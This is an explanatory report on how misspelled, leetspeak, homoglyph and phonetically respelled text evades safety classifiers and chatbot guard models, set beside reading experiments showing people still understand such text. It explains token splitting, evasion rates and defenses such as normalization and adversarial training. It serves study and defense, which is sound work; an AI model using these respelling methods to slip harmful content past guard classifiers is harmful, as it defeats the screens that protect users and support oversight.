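# How well safety classifiers handle misspelled and disguised text that people can still read

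## What the classifiers read, and how respelling changes it

Orthographic obfuscation means writing a word in an altered form so that software misses it but people can still read it. The software is usually a safety classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. Social platforms run these classifiers on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Almost all readers will understand "fone" as "phone", but a classifier that learned from the usual spelling may miss it.

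The harmless word "material" shows the main ways of doing this.

| Spelling | Kind of change | What a reader can still use | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| materail | typo | all eight letters, with only one pair out of order | 2 |
| mateereal | phonetic respelling | the sound | 2 |
| m4teri4l | leetspeak (digits or symbols for letters) | the rough shape of each letter | 2 |
| mаterial | homoglyph (the first "a" is Cyrillic) | the whole appearance | 1 |
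| mat.erial | inserted character | every letter, in the right order | 1 |

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It is easy to compute but a poor guide to how hard the altered text is to read. Swapping in a homoglyph and dropping the first letter of "material" each count as one edit, but hardly anyone would spot the homoglyph, while the dropped letter leaves "aterial". Reading experiments are needed to measure how much effort each kind of change demands of a reader.

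*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) sorts the alterations found in public Facebook posts and earlier papers into ten types, and illustrates each with the phrase "Please like and share". Five types insert something between letters, such as punctuation, ordinary spaces, or a zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen. Two resemble typos, swapping letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighboring key. The rest repeat or delete vowels, substitute lookalike characters, or build one letter out of several symbols.

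This report covers respelled text whose meaning people recover but a classifier does not. It excludes encrypted text, which nobody can read without the key, and text hidden from people. A zero-width space inside a visible word does not exclude the word, because people can still see it. New code words, such as "cloth" for "material", are also excluded because they change the vocabulary rather than the spelling, and only people who have learned the code understand them. Whether a spelling qualifies depends on the classifier, since one may recognize a spelling that another misses.

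### Where the screening happens

Moderation classifiers score what people post on social platforms and newspaper comment pages. Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard one for researchers. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen et al., 2022) describes a training set of 38 million records, drawn from the service's own traffic and translated into several languages. Human annotators labeled the records for toxicity, and training adjusts the model until its scores match those labels.

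Perspective will shut down within weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day, after which nobody can rerun the respelling tests that relied on it. Comparisons over time were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring one public set of prompts with a later version cut the number labeled toxic by 49%.

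A guard model does a similar job for a chatbot, checking the user's request before the chatbot answers or the answer before the user sees it. The surrounding application decides what to do with text the guard labels "unsafe". Because the guard is a separate model, its owner can update it without retraining the chatbot, as Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) point out in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, their report on a small Russian and English guard.

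Developers usually make a guard by fine-tuning an existing language model (training it further) on labeled prompts and responses. The training sets vary widely in size. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard, from 2023, and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, from 2025. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), people labeled part of the Qwen3Guard set, and other Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabeled data. The developers also wrote pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with nearly the same sentence structure, so that the guard would not rely on surface wording, for example by treating an innocent verb such as "make" as a warning sign.

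Some guards also use the chatbot's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines guards trained on synthetic conversations with probes, which are small classifiers trained on these activations.

Refusal training puts the screen inside the chatbot. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the mix and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

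total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on ordinary requests)

A larger α makes the model more likely to refuse, but what it learns to refuse depends partly on phrasing. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the harmless remainder. A version of Llama 3 without its original safeguards refused 3.6% of these remainders. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, it refused 71%, but only 45% after GPT-4o had paraphrased the remainders to be very different from the original wording. If refusals depend that much on wording, changing the spelling might also reduce them, although this experiment did not test that.

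OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3, a refusal-trained model, was similarly sensitive to wording. It answered a technical question about fireworks when the wording was neutral and declined when the wording sounded suspicious, though both versions asked for the same information. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reinforcement learning stage, in which a model earns rewards for good responses. The reward is now a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however the user phrased the request. In principle that should make the spelling of the request matter less.

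Large developers combine these screens. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection working together. Defending a chatbot is easier in one respect than defending a platform, where a respelled word only has to reach human readers. A respelled word sent to a chatbot has to get past the guard and still make sense to the chatbot, so a spelling too mangled for it to interpret does little harm.

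### From letters to tokens

Most of these models never receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and replaces every token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Real vocabularies are large: one comparison model that Lees and colleagues built had 200,000 entries. A toy version with 17 is enough to show the effect:

An example vocabulary for a classifier has 17 numbered entries: 1 "material", 2 "mate", 3 "mat", 4 "rail", 5 "real", 6 "ter", 7 "ial", 8 "m", 9 "a", 10 "t", 11 "e", 12 "r", 13 "i", 14 "l", 15 the digit "4", 16 the full stop, and 17 any character not on the list.

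Let the tokenizer work from left to right and always take the longest entry that fits. (Real ones follow more elaborate rules, to similar effect.)

| Spelling | Tokens | Numbers the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| material | material | 1 |
| m4terial | m, 4, ter, ial | 8, 15, 6, 7 |
| m4teri4l | m, 4, ter, i, 4, l | 8, 15, 6, 13, 15, 14 |
| materail | mate, rail | 2, 4 |
| mateereal | mate, e, real | 2, 11, 5 |
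| mаterial (Cyrillic "а") | m, unlisted character, ter, ial | 8, 17, 6, 7 |
| mat.erial | mat, full stop, e, r, ial | 3, 16, 11, 12, 7 |

Suppose a platform wants to flag posts that offer "material", which is token 1. Its training set contains 1,000 posts with token 1, and annotators marked 900 of them harmful, so the classifier learns to treat the token as strong evidence of harm. Then someone posts "m4terial", which is split into "m", "4", "ter" and "ial" (tokens 8, 15, 6 and 7). Nothing the classifier learned about token 1 carries over to these tokens automatically. In a full-sized vocabulary, "ter" and "ial" would be pieces of hundreds of unrelated words, and "m" and "4" would be common, mostly in harmless posts. The typo "materail" is split into "mate" and "rail", two ordinary words unrelated to the intended meaning.

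The classifier may lack evidence when a word is respelled, but not always. If the training set had enough posts with "m4terial", the model could learn that sequence like any other. The rest of the post may also show what it is about.

Homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike, are the purest case because swapping them changes only the character codes. Computers store each character as a number in the Unicode standard. Latin "a" is U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" is U+0430, and the two look the same in most fonts. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that replacing 20% of characters with lookalikes reduced a detector's success at identifying AI-written text from 100% to 59%, and that replacing more did not reduce it further. Such a detector is a different kind of classifier, but it also works on tokens. A defender can map lookalikes back to plain letters before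 classification, which is one of several kinds of normalization.

Real tokenizers show the same pattern as the toy example. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared two kinds of damage across five families of tokenizer. At a 10% corruption rate, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. People would probably find the missing word more disruptive. The effect on a model also depends on the kind of damage, not only on how many tokens change. When the two kinds were matched on the number of altered tokens, losing a word shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much as character changes did. Tao and colleagues also trained a model that reads single characters, so a misspelling cannot break a word into extra tokens. Under character noise, it kept 70% of its performance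 on a sentence-similarity task, compared with 49% to 55% for three models with ordinary tokenizers.

*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, finds that those that keep words whole tend to handle typos such as "doctro" for "doctor" worse than those that use small pieces. The pieces also cause a problem, because misspellings produce rare tokens on which a model has had little training (*LiteToken*, 2026).

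*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) finds that language models generally do better when no word in the input is split into several tokens. Rare words are split more often, so rarity may account for part of that gap. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) isolates the effect of splitting by keeping the spelling intact and changing only the split. Language models often still perform surprisingly well, though performance tends to fall as the pieces get smaller. Some models can therefore recognize a word from its fragments, and a capable chatbot may do so where a small safety classifier cannot. Safety classifiers do have trouble with fragmented words. In *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, most of the misses that remained after fine-tuning involved inserted spaces, homoglyphs and leetspeak.

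### Measuring a miss

Researchers measure the effect of respelling with tests like this hypothetical one. A classifier scores 1,000 harmless texts, 100 harmful texts, and the same 100 harmful texts after respelling. It flags any text that scores 0.5 or more.

| | Harmless (1,000) | Harmful, as written (100) | Harmful, respelled (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 or more | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| 0.5 to under 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
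| 0.1 to under 0.5 | 150 | 6 | 25 |
| Under 0.1 | 800 | 4 | 25 |
| **Detection rate** (harmful texts flagged) | | 90% | 50% |
| **Evasion rate** (harmful texts missed) | | 10% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** (harmless texts flagged) | 5% | | |
| **Detection at a 1% false positive rate** | | 80% | 30% |
| **AUC** | | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Detection and evasion rates always add up to 100%, and both depend on the threshold, which differs from study to study. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective often picked a threshold arbitrarily and did not report it, even though a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% probability. Fixing the false positive rate determines the threshold. In the table, a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a threshold of 0.9, which flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless texts. At that threshold, the classifier catches 80 harmful texts as written and 30 after respelling.

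AUC, short for area under the curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If texts in the same band count as ties, the AUC for the respelled texts is 0.30 × 0.995 + 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 0.81. AUC can understate a large drop in detection. Here it falls by 0.15, while detection at a 1% false positive rate falls from 80% to 30%.

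Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a busy chatbot, since it would mean wrongly blocking 10,000 of every million harmless messages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Cunningham and colleagues' system, set thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives under fixed limits. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated theirs to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Accepting more false positives frustrates legitimate users, as Anthropic knew it would when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, August 2026).

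A detection rate is nearly useless without a false positive rate. Oblakov and colleagues note that a classifier that labels everything unsafe gets a perfect score on a test set containing only attacks. Scores can also be misleading when the set includes harmless items. On one public benchmark, a guard in their comparison scored 96 out of 100 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, despite a false positive rate of 100%.

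Tests need to respell harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because people with nothing to hide also make typos, and altering only the harmful requests would miss any rise in false positives. When Oblakov and colleagues altered a matched set of both, their guard's evasion rate rose from 4.1% to 12.3%, and its false positive rate rose from 5.3% to 13.9%.

A classifier's score on altered text means little without its score on the same text unaltered. If it misses 50% of respelled posts but also misses 50% of the originals, respelling has not raised its miss rate. Bhalerao and colleagues report both scores for their own classifier of Facebook posts that fish for likes and for a rival method. The two had similar AUCs on altered posts, 0.67 for their system and 0.64 for the rival. On unaltered posts, the figures were 0.70 and 0.76. Alteration therefore lowered their system's AUC by 0.03 and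 the rival's by 0.12, but their system was the worse of the two on unaltered posts.

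## Reading experiments: why people can still read altered words

Readers, like classifiers, should be tested on both altered text and the same text spelled normally. Measuring accuracy alone misses much of the added difficulty, because people can often work out a mangled word if they take long enough. Psychologists therefore measure how many milliseconds (ms) readers take to press a button or how long their eyes rest on a word.

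### Digits that pass for letters

Masked priming measures what a string of characters does for a reader who barely had time to see it. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, ran each trial in four steps:

1. A row of seven # signs fills the center of the screen for 500 ms.
2. The prime, for example "484NDON", replaces it for 40 ms.
3. The target, "abandon", covers the prime in lowercase and slightly larger type.
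4. The participant presses one button if the target is a word and another if it is not. Half of the targets are invented, such as "fengile".

Nobody told the participants about the primes, which appeared for 40 ms, too short a time to read them consciously. The target "abandon" is always spelled normally. If people respond to it faster after "484NDON" than after an unrelated word, they must have extracted part of "abandon" from the altered string.

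Manuel Perea, Jon Andoni Duñabeitia and Manuel Carreiras had already tried the method on leetspeak, using Spanish words of six to eight letters. The prime "M4T3R14L" sped up recognition of "MATERIAL" almost as much as "MATERIAL" itself did, because its digits look like the letters they replace. The prime "M5T6R28L", whose digits do not resemble the missing letters, helped little more than "MOTURUOL", which has wrong letters in the same places.

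Perea and colleagues showed both prime and target in capitals, so some of the benefit might have come from their shapes overlapping on the screen. Kinoshita and colleagues removed that possibility by putting only the prime in capitals. They also tested whether a lookalike letter works as well as a lookalike digit. In an experiment with 37 students, they replaced every A, I, S and B in each of 120 seven-letter words with a similar digit, a dissimilar digit, a similar letter or a dissimilar letter.

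| Prime shown before "abandon" | What replaces the letters | Average response time | Time saved against an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABANDON | nothing | 504 ms | 53 ms |
| 484NDON | similar digits | 509 ms | 48 ms |
| HRHNDON | similar letters | 519 ms | 38 ms |
| DWDNDON | dissimilar letters | 527 ms | 30 ms |
| 676NDON | dissimilar digits | 530 ms | 27 ms |
| PRODUCT | (unrelated word) | 557 ms | |

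Statistically, the lookalike digits worked as well as the correct spelling. They beat the dissimilar digits by 21 ms, whereas lookalike letters beat dissimilar letters by only 8 ms, an advantage small enough to be chance. When the students had to identify single characters flashed for 40 ms, they confused A with H about as often as A with 4, so the digits' larger advantage was not simply due to closer resemblance.

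Kinoshita and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between letters. Someone deciding whether a string is a word tries to match each shape to a letter. The best match for "4" is A, but the best match for "H" is H, even when it replaces an A. Replacing a letter with another letter therefore gives the reader evidence for the wrong word, however similar the two look. Such a prime still helps because most of its letters are correct, but it helps less than a leetspeak prime.

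Closer lookalikes seem to be exceptions to this rule. Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet (2023), in *Breaking the boundaries*, cite experiments in which "obiect" primed "OBJECT" about as well as the correct spelling did, and better than "obaect". Similarly, "docurnent", where "rn" imitates "m", also primed "DOCUMENT". A lowercase "i" is probably much more like "j" than H is like A. In the 2013 study, the students misidentified similar letters 44% of the time and dissimilar ones 41%, so the "similar" letters were not very similar. A true homoglyph such as Cyrillic "а" is a more extreme case than "obiect", because the reader sees no difference.

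All of these experiments measure how much faster people recognize a correctly spelled word after seeing an altered version of it. They do not measure how well people read a page on which the altered spelling stays in view.

### Letters out of order

A popular internet text written in scrambled words claims that the order of a word's inner letters hardly matters as long as the first and last stay in place. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that the text wrongly credits this finding to Cambridge University. Keith Rayner and colleagues tested the idea in 2006 by tracking people's eyes as they read sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". People read these fairly fluently, but their eyes rested longer on the words and went back to them more often. Letter swaps at the beginning of a word disrupted reading most, followed by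 swaps at the end and then inside the word.

Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, found the same order of difficulty and measured the differences in reading time. They swapped two neighboring letters in every word of five or more letters, in sentences that averaged about 11 words. Inner swaps ("porblem") slowed reading compared with normal text. Sentences with swaps at the end of words ("problme") took about 425 ms longer to read than sentences with inner swaps, and sentences with swaps at the beginning ("rpoblem") took 457 ms longer than those with swaps at the end.

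The swaps barely affected comprehension. The 40 participants answered 94% of comprehension questions correctly, and the position of the swap made no difference to their scores. The researchers then asked them to circle any word they had not understood. Thirty-one circled none of the swapped words, and nobody circled more than two, although they circled nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam". The instructions had warned participants that some letters might be mixed up, an advantage that someone scrolling through comments would not have.

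Half of the participants were 65 or older. Letter swaps at the beginning of words slowed them by about half a second more per sentence than they slowed the young adults. In a second experiment, with new participants, the computer corrected each word as soon as the reader's eyes moved past it, and the age difference disappeared. Older readers seem to recognize scrambled words at first sight as flexibly as young readers do, and to spend the extra time going back to check.

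Combining alterations can make text much harder to read. In *Reading without spaces*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) gave French speakers seven-word sentences. Three words in each sentence had two inner consonants swapped, and half of the sentences had no spaces. One group read silently and another read aloud.

| Text | Silent reading time per sentence | Speed aloud (words per minute) | Altered or matching words pronounced correctly |
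|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,875 ms | 157 | 98.8% |
| Letters swapped | 2,107 ms | 133 | 94.3% |
| No spaces | 3,198 ms | 103 | 85.3% |
| No spaces, letters swapped | 3,504 ms | 72 | 69.8% |

With normal spacing, the swaps lengthened silent reading by 12% and lowered accuracy in reading aloud by 4.5 percentage points. Without spaces, they lowered accuracy by 15.5 points. Some of these errors don't necessarily mean that the reader failed to recognize the word. The most common error on swapped words was pronouncing the letters as printed, which a reader might do while knowing the intended word. Each sentence also disappeared after four seconds, and any word the reader had not reached counted as wrong. Still, people who rated the difficulty from 0 to 100 gave swapped text 19 and swapped text without spaces 69. It is fair to call a normally spaced sentence with a few inner-letter swaps "easily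 read", but not text that is altered much more than that.

Swapping letters also disrupts reading much less than replacing them. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, used a display that changed as people read. A sentence contained "mnokey" or "mrekey" until the reader's eyes crossed an invisible line just before the word, when the computer changed it to "monkey". The reader therefore saw the altered version only out of the corner of the eye. On average, people then looked at "monkey" for 250 ms if the preview had been correct, 257 ms if two letters had been swapped, and 290 ms if two had been replaced.

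The 100 participants also took many tests of spelling, vocabulary, reading and memory. Better readers were faster overall, but the scores hardly predicted how much a swap or a replacement slowed anyone down. The participants were all students or staff at one university and had no known reading difficulties, so the result applies only to skilled adult readers.

### Reading by sound

A phonetic respelling such as "mateereal" for "material" stays readable despite its replaced and added letters because it keeps the word's sound. Most readers turn print into sound without trying to. The main evidence for this is the pseudohomophone effect. Pseudohomophones are invented spellings that sound like real words, such as "lepht" for "left". When people have to decide quickly whether a string is a word, they wrongly accept pseudohomophones more often than other invented strings, or take longer to reject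 them.

Costello, Caffarra and colleagues (2021), in *Reading without phonology*, compared hearing readers of Spanish with skilled readers who had been deaf since before they could learn to speak. Spanish spelling follows sound closely, so Spanish should push people to read by sound if any language does. The hearing group wrongly accepted as real words 17% of pseudohomophones (invented strings that sound like real words) and under 5% of other invented strings. The deaf group's error rates were about 5% and 4%, too close to count as a difference.

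Recordings from scalp electrodes showed the same pattern. About 400 ms after a string appears, the brain produces a response that is usually larger for invented strings than for real words. In hearing readers, pseudohomophones produced a smaller response than other invented strings, much as real words do. In deaf readers, the two kinds of invented string produced similar responses. The deaf participants were also faster and more accurate overall, so not relying on sound did not put them at a disadvantage. These results may not extend to less skilled deaf readers, because an earlier study of such readers in Spanish found signs that they read by sound.

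The effect does not appear in every task, even among hearing people. Kunert and Scheepers (2014), in *Speed and accuracy of dyslexic versus typical word recognition*, showed people a real word and an invented string together for three seconds and asked them to look only at the word. Pseudohomophones such as "lepht" distracted neither the 10 dyslexic students nor the 12 others more than other pronounceable strings such as "stoint" did. The study is weak evidence against an effect that many other experiments have found, because with such small groups it could easily have missed a modest effect. One of the researchers had also made up the pseudohomophones by ear, so some may not have sounded right to the participants.

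A brain study of misspelled words suggests that letters and sound may also work together. The study, *Misspelled-Word Reading Modulates Late Cortical Dynamics* (You, Saranpää and colleagues, 2025), replaced up to three inner letters in Finnish words of seven or eight letters, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, so that every result was pronounceable. In English, "mystery" might become "mystygy". On one trial in ten, a sentence followed with its first word missing, and participants judged whether the word they had just worked out could fill the gap, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

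| Letters replaced | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 1,220 ms |
| 1 | 85% | 1,271 ms |
| 2 | 68% | 1,431 ms |
| 3 | 50% | 1,502 ms |

One wrong letter did not significantly affect accuracy, but with three wrong letters people could only guess. The prime "484NDON" also differs from "ABANDON" by three characters, yet it worked as well as the correct spelling. However, the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

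You and colleagues also recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces in 23 people. Misspelled and correct words did not produce reliably different activity until at least 300 ms after the word appeared, which is late for word recognition, and the difference lasted for more than half a second. The precentral cortex, which helps to control speech, was one of the three main areas involved and the only one to respond to how unusual a string's letter pairs were. You and colleagues suggest that readers who fail to recognize a misspelled word by sight may silently sound it out. They caution that three quarters of the words in the experiment were misspelled, which may have encouraged people to sound out everything.

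Phonetic respellings are probably easiest to read for hearing people who convert letters to sound fluently. Skilled deaf readers may find them harder when few of the original letters remain. Costello and colleagues did not test this, since neither of their experiments required participants to work out which word a respelling stood for. Participants picked out animal names in one experiment and judged whether strings were words in the other. A reader who knows that "fone" means "phone" can still correctly answer that it is not a word.

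Dyslexic readers often have trouble converting unfamiliar spellings into sound, so phonetic respellings ought to slow them more than they slow other readers. Kunert and Scheepers's dyslexic students were slower at everything, taking roughly 0.7 to 0.9 seconds to begin favoring the real word, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 seconds for the others. Swapped letters may be a smaller problem. Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues (2024), in *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed-Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading*, found that 18 dyslexic children, like other children, gained more from a preview of a word with two letters swapped than from one with two letters replaced. On some measures the swap disrupted their reading less than it did other children's, perhaps because they remembered the correct spelling less exactly.

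None of these experiments compared native speakers with second-language readers. A person who learned English mainly from print might sound out "mateereal" by the rules of another language, in which "ee" stands for a different vowel. Leetspeak should not cause this problem because it relies on the shapes of characters, but both predictions still need testing.

### Three explanations

One explanation for why people can read altered words is that the brain's letter detectors tolerate some distortion. In the Local Combination Detector model, which Fernández-López and colleagues describe, successive layers of neurons respond to simple visual features, then letters, then words. A "4" can activate the detector for A, and "rn" can activate the one for m. The model accounts for leetspeak, homoglyphs and bad handwriting. In its simplest form, it also predicts that a given lookalike will help the reader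 by the same amount in any task.

People can read "porblem" even though two of its letters are swapped, which tolerance of odd letter shapes does not explain. Several models assume that readers store the order of letters loosely. One of these, the open-bigram model, represents a word as all its pairs of letters in the order they appear, whether or not they are adjacent. The word "farm" becomes FA, FR, FM, AR, AM and RM. Swapping the middle letters to give "fram" keeps every pair except AR, while replacing them to give "folm" keeps only FM. The model therefore predicts that swaps will do much less harm than replacements, as Lee and colleagues found with "mnokey" and "mrekey". Older models that assign each letter to a numbered slot predict equal harm, because both changes put the wrong letter in two slots.

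The loose-order models differ on which letter positions matter most. SERIOL, a relative of the open-bigram model, gives the outer letters an advantage because inner letters are crowded by neighbors on both sides. This fits the finding that "rpoblem" and "problme" are harder to read than words with inner letters swapped. The original version of a competing model, SOLAR, gave letters less weight the further right they were, so it wrongly predicted that swaps at the end would be the least harmful. Its author later revised the model.

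In the noisy-channel account of reading, the reader receives an imperfect signal, damaged by bad eyesight, printing or spelling, and infers which word most probably produced it. This account predicts that how much a lookalike helps will depend on the task. *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition* (Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues, 2015) tested that prediction. Students saw a string such as "ABI" for a second, then a 40 ms prime, then a target, and judged whether the target matched the first string.

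For one group, the targets that did not match contained letters such as H, R and L, so the students had to tell H from A. The lookalike prime "HRL" helped them no more than "DWG" (487 ms against 485 ms). For the other group, those targets contained only unrelated letters such as C and Z, so confusing H with A could not cause mistakes. These students responded 30 ms faster after "HRL" than after "DWG". The shapes were the same in both groups, so a fixed link between shapes and letters cannot explain the difference. The two other explanations can still be partly right, since letter detectors and loose letter order could supply the evidence that the reader then weighs.

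The same reasoning applies to whole words in context. A reader who sees "form" might consider two possibilities, that the writer meant "form" or that the writer meant "from" and mistyped it. In this example, writers who mean "from" type "form" 1% of the time, and writers who mean "form" type it correctly 98% of the time. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | "a letter form her sister" | "she signed the form" |
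|---|---|---|
| Probability of "from", judging by context alone | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| × chance of typing "form" when meaning "from" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| = weight for "from" | 0.00999 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of "form", judging by context alone | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| × chance of typing "form" when meaning "form" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| = weight for "form" | 0.00098 | 0.9702 |
| **Final probability that the writer meant "from"** | **91%** | **0.01%** |

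The final probability is the weight for "from" divided by the sum of both weights. In the first sentence, context outweighs the letters, and the reader takes "form" as a typo. In the second, the reader takes the word as written. A reader can make this correction only if the surrounding words are clear, which may be one reason why text becomes harder to read as alterations increase.

Few words turn into one another when their inner letters are scrambled, which makes it easier for readers to identify scrambled words from context. Sperduti and Moreo took the 1,094,782 different strings in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and alphabetized the inner letters of each. Only 1,372 of them, about 0.12%, became identical to another string. Alphabetizing all the letters raised the number to 13,904, or 1.27%.

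The percentages understate the problem. The researchers split the texts at spaces, and a list of over a million "words" must include many names, numbers and oddities that hardly anyone uses. The words that collide include some of the most common in English, such as "from", "there", "three" and "could". More than 2.5 million sentences in the collection contain at least one.

Sperduti and Moreo therefore tested whether context could separate them. They blanked out the ambiguous word in each of those sentences and had BERT, a language model from 2018, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time. It almost never confused "cloud" with "could", but it chose "sceptre" more than half the time when the right answer was "spectre". The other words in each sentence kept their normal spelling, so the test was easier than reading fully scrambled text.

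The researchers also trained small versions of BERT on Wikipedia text with the inner letters of each word sorted. After four times as much training, these models scored almost as well on a set of language tasks as a version trained on normal text (0.709 against 0.712). English spelling evidently contains more information than a reader needs, but a person still needs time to recover a word from what is left.

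### The same altered text, given to people and software

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, tested people and language software on the same kinds of visually altered text. Their program, VIPER (short for "visual perturber"), goes through a text one character at a time and replaces each with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.4, about 20 characters change in a sentence of 50. The replacements come from one of three lists:

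- The "easy" list has one substitute for each letter, the same letter with an accent or similar mark.
- The description-based list uses the official names of Unicode characters to find other versions of the same letter, some of which look quite different from it.
- The image-based list compares characters as small pictures, 24 pixels square, and picks the ones with the most similar pixels, even if they are different letters.

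Six people with native or near-native English typed out what they thought the original sentences were. They reproduced 75% of the "easy" sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. This doesn't mean the altered sentences were easier to read, since people make copying mistakes in any text and the two sets differed in how many quotation marks they had, a common source of errors. The other two lists were harder, and the image-based one was the hardest, partly because it could turn an "h" into a "b" and changed digits. Even with 80% of characters subject to replacement, people recovered at least 93% of characters on average, which still allows three or four wrong characters in a sentence of 50. The researchers did not report how long people took.

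Eger and colleagues tested the software on four tasks: working out a word's pronunciation, labeling words by part of speech, grouping words into phrases, and detecting toxic comments. They divided each system's score on altered text by its score on the original text, so a ratio of 1 meant no loss. They used the description-based list for the main tests.

Every system performed much worse, with losses of up to 82%. Altering 10% of characters reduced the pronunciation system's performance by about 40%. With 40% altered, all three systems that labeled parts of speech fell below 60% of their original scores. The "easy" list did almost exactly as much damage as the description-based one, although people found it much easier to read. The software had learned each character as an unrelated symbol, so it processed a letter with a small accent as no more similar to the original than one with a completely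 different shape.

The toxicity classifier appeared to hold up best, losing 30% of its original score only when 90% of characters were subject to replacement. Some of that resilience comes from Eger and colleagues' use of AUC, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that started at 0.97 would score 0.68 after a 30% loss, and would lose only about 48% if it fell to random guessing. The results for individual comments were less reassuring. With only 10% of characters subject to replacement, about 24% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score than before, while about 3% of harmless comments received a higher one.

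Eger and colleagues then tried to protect the systems by giving them the pixels of each character instead of an arbitrary code, so that "é" and "e" would start out similar. On its own, this visual defense helped a great deal with pronunciation but slightly harmed the two tasks that label words and phrases. The researchers suspect that the large language model between the characters and the final task diluted the visual information. Later models extended the idea by processing whole lines of text as images.

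Adversarial training, which means altering some of the training text as well, was more dependable. With half of the characters subject to replacement, it improved part-of-speech labeling by about 12 percentage points. Adding the visual input raised the gain to about 20 points, even though that input alone had made the system worse. Training on altered text seems to have enabled the software to use the visual input.

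A much simpler defense replaced every unusual character with the ordinary one whose image was most similar. It restored performance almost to normal against the "easy" list, but slightly reduced performance on unaltered text. Against the description-based list, combining adversarial training with visual input worked better than this simpler defense on every task except toxic comments. No defense matched human readers. Even with the combined defense, the system that grouped words into phrases scored below 60% of its original level when 90% of characters were subject to replacement.

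## Field observation: how people respell words online

Eger and colleagues chose VIPER's replacement characters themselves, and many classifier tests also use alterations that researchers devised. Field studies examine what people actually post, which can be very different. Researchers searched Reddit for 31 offensive spellings generated by VIPER and found only one that at least 50 people had used.

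### Finding respellings by their sound

That search comes from *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which set out to collect the respellings that people write. Nobody knows in advance which spellings to search for, so the researchers assumed that a respelling usually sounds like the original word and differs from it by only a few characters. Their program, Anthro, works in four steps:

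1. It takes in about 18 million texts from nine collections, including tweets, search queries, and comments on Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites. Researchers had assembled most of these collections to study abuse.
2. It gives every distinct string a code for its sound. The code is based on Soundex, a system for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. Consonants that sound alike share a digit, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Anthro also treats some symbols as the letters they resemble ("@" counts as "a") and can keep the first two letters instead of one.
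3. It groups all the strings that have the same code.
4. To find respellings of a word, it goes to the word's group and keeps the strings within a chosen edit distance.

With two opening letters kept, "material" becomes MA364. Here is how the method would treat some similar strings:

| String | Sound code | Edits from "material" | Listed if the limit is 1 edit? | Listed if the limit is 3 edits? |
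|---|---|---|---|---|
| m@terial | MA364 | 1 | yes | yes |
| mateereal | MA364 | 2 | no | yes |
| materiel | MA364 | 1 | yes | yes |
| maturely | MA364 | 4 | no | no |
| mitral | MI364 | 3 | no | no |
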